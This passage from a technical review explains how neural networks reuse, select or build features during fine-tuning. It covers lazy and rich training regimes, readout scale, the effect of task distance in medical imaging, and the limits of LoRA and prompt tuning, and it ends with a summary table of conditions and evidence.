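| **Rich** | Selects and refines a subset of old features | Learns a few features, old or new |
| **Lazy** | Reuses old features with little adaptation | Gets no benefit from pretraining or from a task that needs few features |

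Large weights overall, or a large new readout, push the network towards the bottom right. The effect of a large readout depends on how it got its size. The large readouts found to protect features were trained as probes, so their weights already fitted the useful features. Anguita and colleagues instead reset every readout weight to the same value, which removes the advantage of features that pretraining made strong.

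The balance of initial weight sizes across layers decides how far a network can refine old features as well as reuse them. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers moves the network towards the rich regime. In ResNet-18 experiments with 50 random choices of the two held-out classes, this improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the individual settings did not rank consistently. Starting with larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy.

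Feature learning, as these theories use the term, is here mostly a change in how strongly the network responds to its inputs. Each hidden unit in a diagonal network receives one input, so it can respond more or less strongly to that input but can't combine it with another. A "new" feature in such a network is an input that pretraining didn't use. The ResNet results are also compatible with selection among existing features, but counting active dimensions could miss a new feature that varies little.

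### Distance from the original training data

Base features should be less useful when the new task has less in common with the old one. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) expresses this in a simple linear model:

new target = α × old target + √(1 − α²) × something unrelated

If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, a feature for the old target can account for α² of the variation in the new one, which is 64% when α is 0.8 but only 25% when α is 0.5. The network has to account for the rest in some other way. In the paper's simulations, transfer helped more as the tasks became more similar, but it helped little when the network was almost lazy on the new task.

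Engineers often build medical imaging models from networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs look nothing like X-rays. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) found that this pretraining brought little benefit on two large medical tasks, and that small, simple networks performed about as well as the standard ImageNet designs. The paper attributes some of the differences that pretraining did make to the excessive size of the standard networks rather than to sophisticated reuse of features.

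They also found that some benefits of pretraining came from the scale of the weights and didn't depend on features. Random weights with the same scale in each layer could provide these benefits without any pretrained detectors. This fits the theory that weight scale influences whether training is lazy or rich. ImageNet pretraining may therefore improve a medical model even if the model doesn't use what it learned about photographs.

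*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) reports more favourable results. Transfer helped in most cases across several benchmarks, and feature reuse played an important part in its success. The experiments varied the amount of data, the type of model and the distance between the pretraining and medical images. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a network can learn features from a large medical dataset that it can't learn from a small one.

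How much pretraining helps doesn't show what fine-tuning did to the features. If pretraining gives no advantage, the network may have replaced its old features, or the old features may have been adequate but no better than those it could learn from the scans. If pretraining helps a lot, the network may still have built a tumour detector by combining old edge and texture features. Deciding between these possibilities would require predicting the fine-tuned model's responses from the base model's responses to the same scans.

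A model seems to need larger changes when its original training didn't require the distinctions that the new task depends on. This doesn't always match how unfamiliar the images look. Photographs of cars look like many other photographs, yet a new readout did badly on them in Jia and colleagues' experiments. Letters look very different from photographs, but Janini and colleagues could easily identify them using a network trained on objects. An X-ray task that depends on a clear bright edge could be easy for an ImageNet model, while one that depends on a faint texture could be hard.

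The best method also depends on the quality of the base features. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could do better than a probe on shifted images when the pretrained model was weaker. Protecting old features is only worthwhile if they are good for the new task.

### Full fine-tuning, low-rank updates and prompts

Full fine-tuning can make any change that the network's design allows. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the changes by keeping the original weight matrix W and adding the product of two thin matrices:

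W′ = W + UV

If W is 768 by 768 and U has eight columns, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, and the update has rank at most eight.

LoRA's low rank limits how many independent changes it can make to a layer, but it doesn't limit the layer to reweighting. An update of rank 1 can replace all the incoming weights of one unit, turning it into a completely different detector. Doubling the gain of 100 existing units usually needs rank 100, because each unit's incoming weights have to change in their own direction. Boursier and Flammarion note that LoRA could solve their task with one missing feature.

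Prompts have a different limitation. Suppose they take a quarter of a patch's attention in one attention head (one of the parallel averages that a self-attention layer computes). The update is then three-quarters of the old average plus a contribution from the prompts. If the patch previously drew twice as much on a bird's bill as on the foliage, it still does. Prompts at that layer can weaken the old average and add to it, but they can't change the proportions within it.

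Later layers receive the altered tokens, so their attention can shift from foliage to the bird's bill. The share of attention that prompts take also varies from patch to patch, and this variation can carry information. Prompts can therefore produce new features deeper in the network, even though the original weights stay fixed.

In the CLIP experiments with sparse autoencoders, full fine-tuning changed the active dictionary items much more than prompts did, but those experiments also differed in other ways. The argument that LoRA can build a feature comes from algebra and a two-layer model, so it doesn't establish what LoRA usually does in a large vision model.

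### Conditions and likely outcomes

| Condition | Expected outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large output scale or readout at the start | Hidden features barely move, and training reweights gradient features | Strong in theory, with supporting experiments on small networks |
| Small starting output and long training | Hidden features change substantially | Strong in theory, less direct for large vision models |
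| Good base features and an untrained readout | Features distort, and accuracy on shifted images often falls | Strong: a proof for linear networks and tests on ten shifted image sets |
| Good base features and a readout trained first | Features change little, and accuracy holds up on familiar and shifted images | Good for real images, but weaker if the base model lacks a needed feature |
| One missing feature, a spare unit and a fast-learning readout | The network builds the feature and keeps the old ones | Proof and simulations, in two-layer networks only |
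| A task that needs only some of the old features | Fine-tuning selects and strengthens a subset | Moderate: simplified theory and indirect measurements on CIFAR-100 |
| Distinctions far from those in the original training | Old features help less, and larger changes are needed | Clear in theory, mixed in medical imaging |
| Low-rank updates | The network can build a few detectors but can't rescale many units separately | Mathematical argument, with little evidence about typical behaviour |
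| Prompts | Mostly old features remain prominent, though later layers can form new ones | Moderate: eleven datasets, but one CLIP model and one dictionary |
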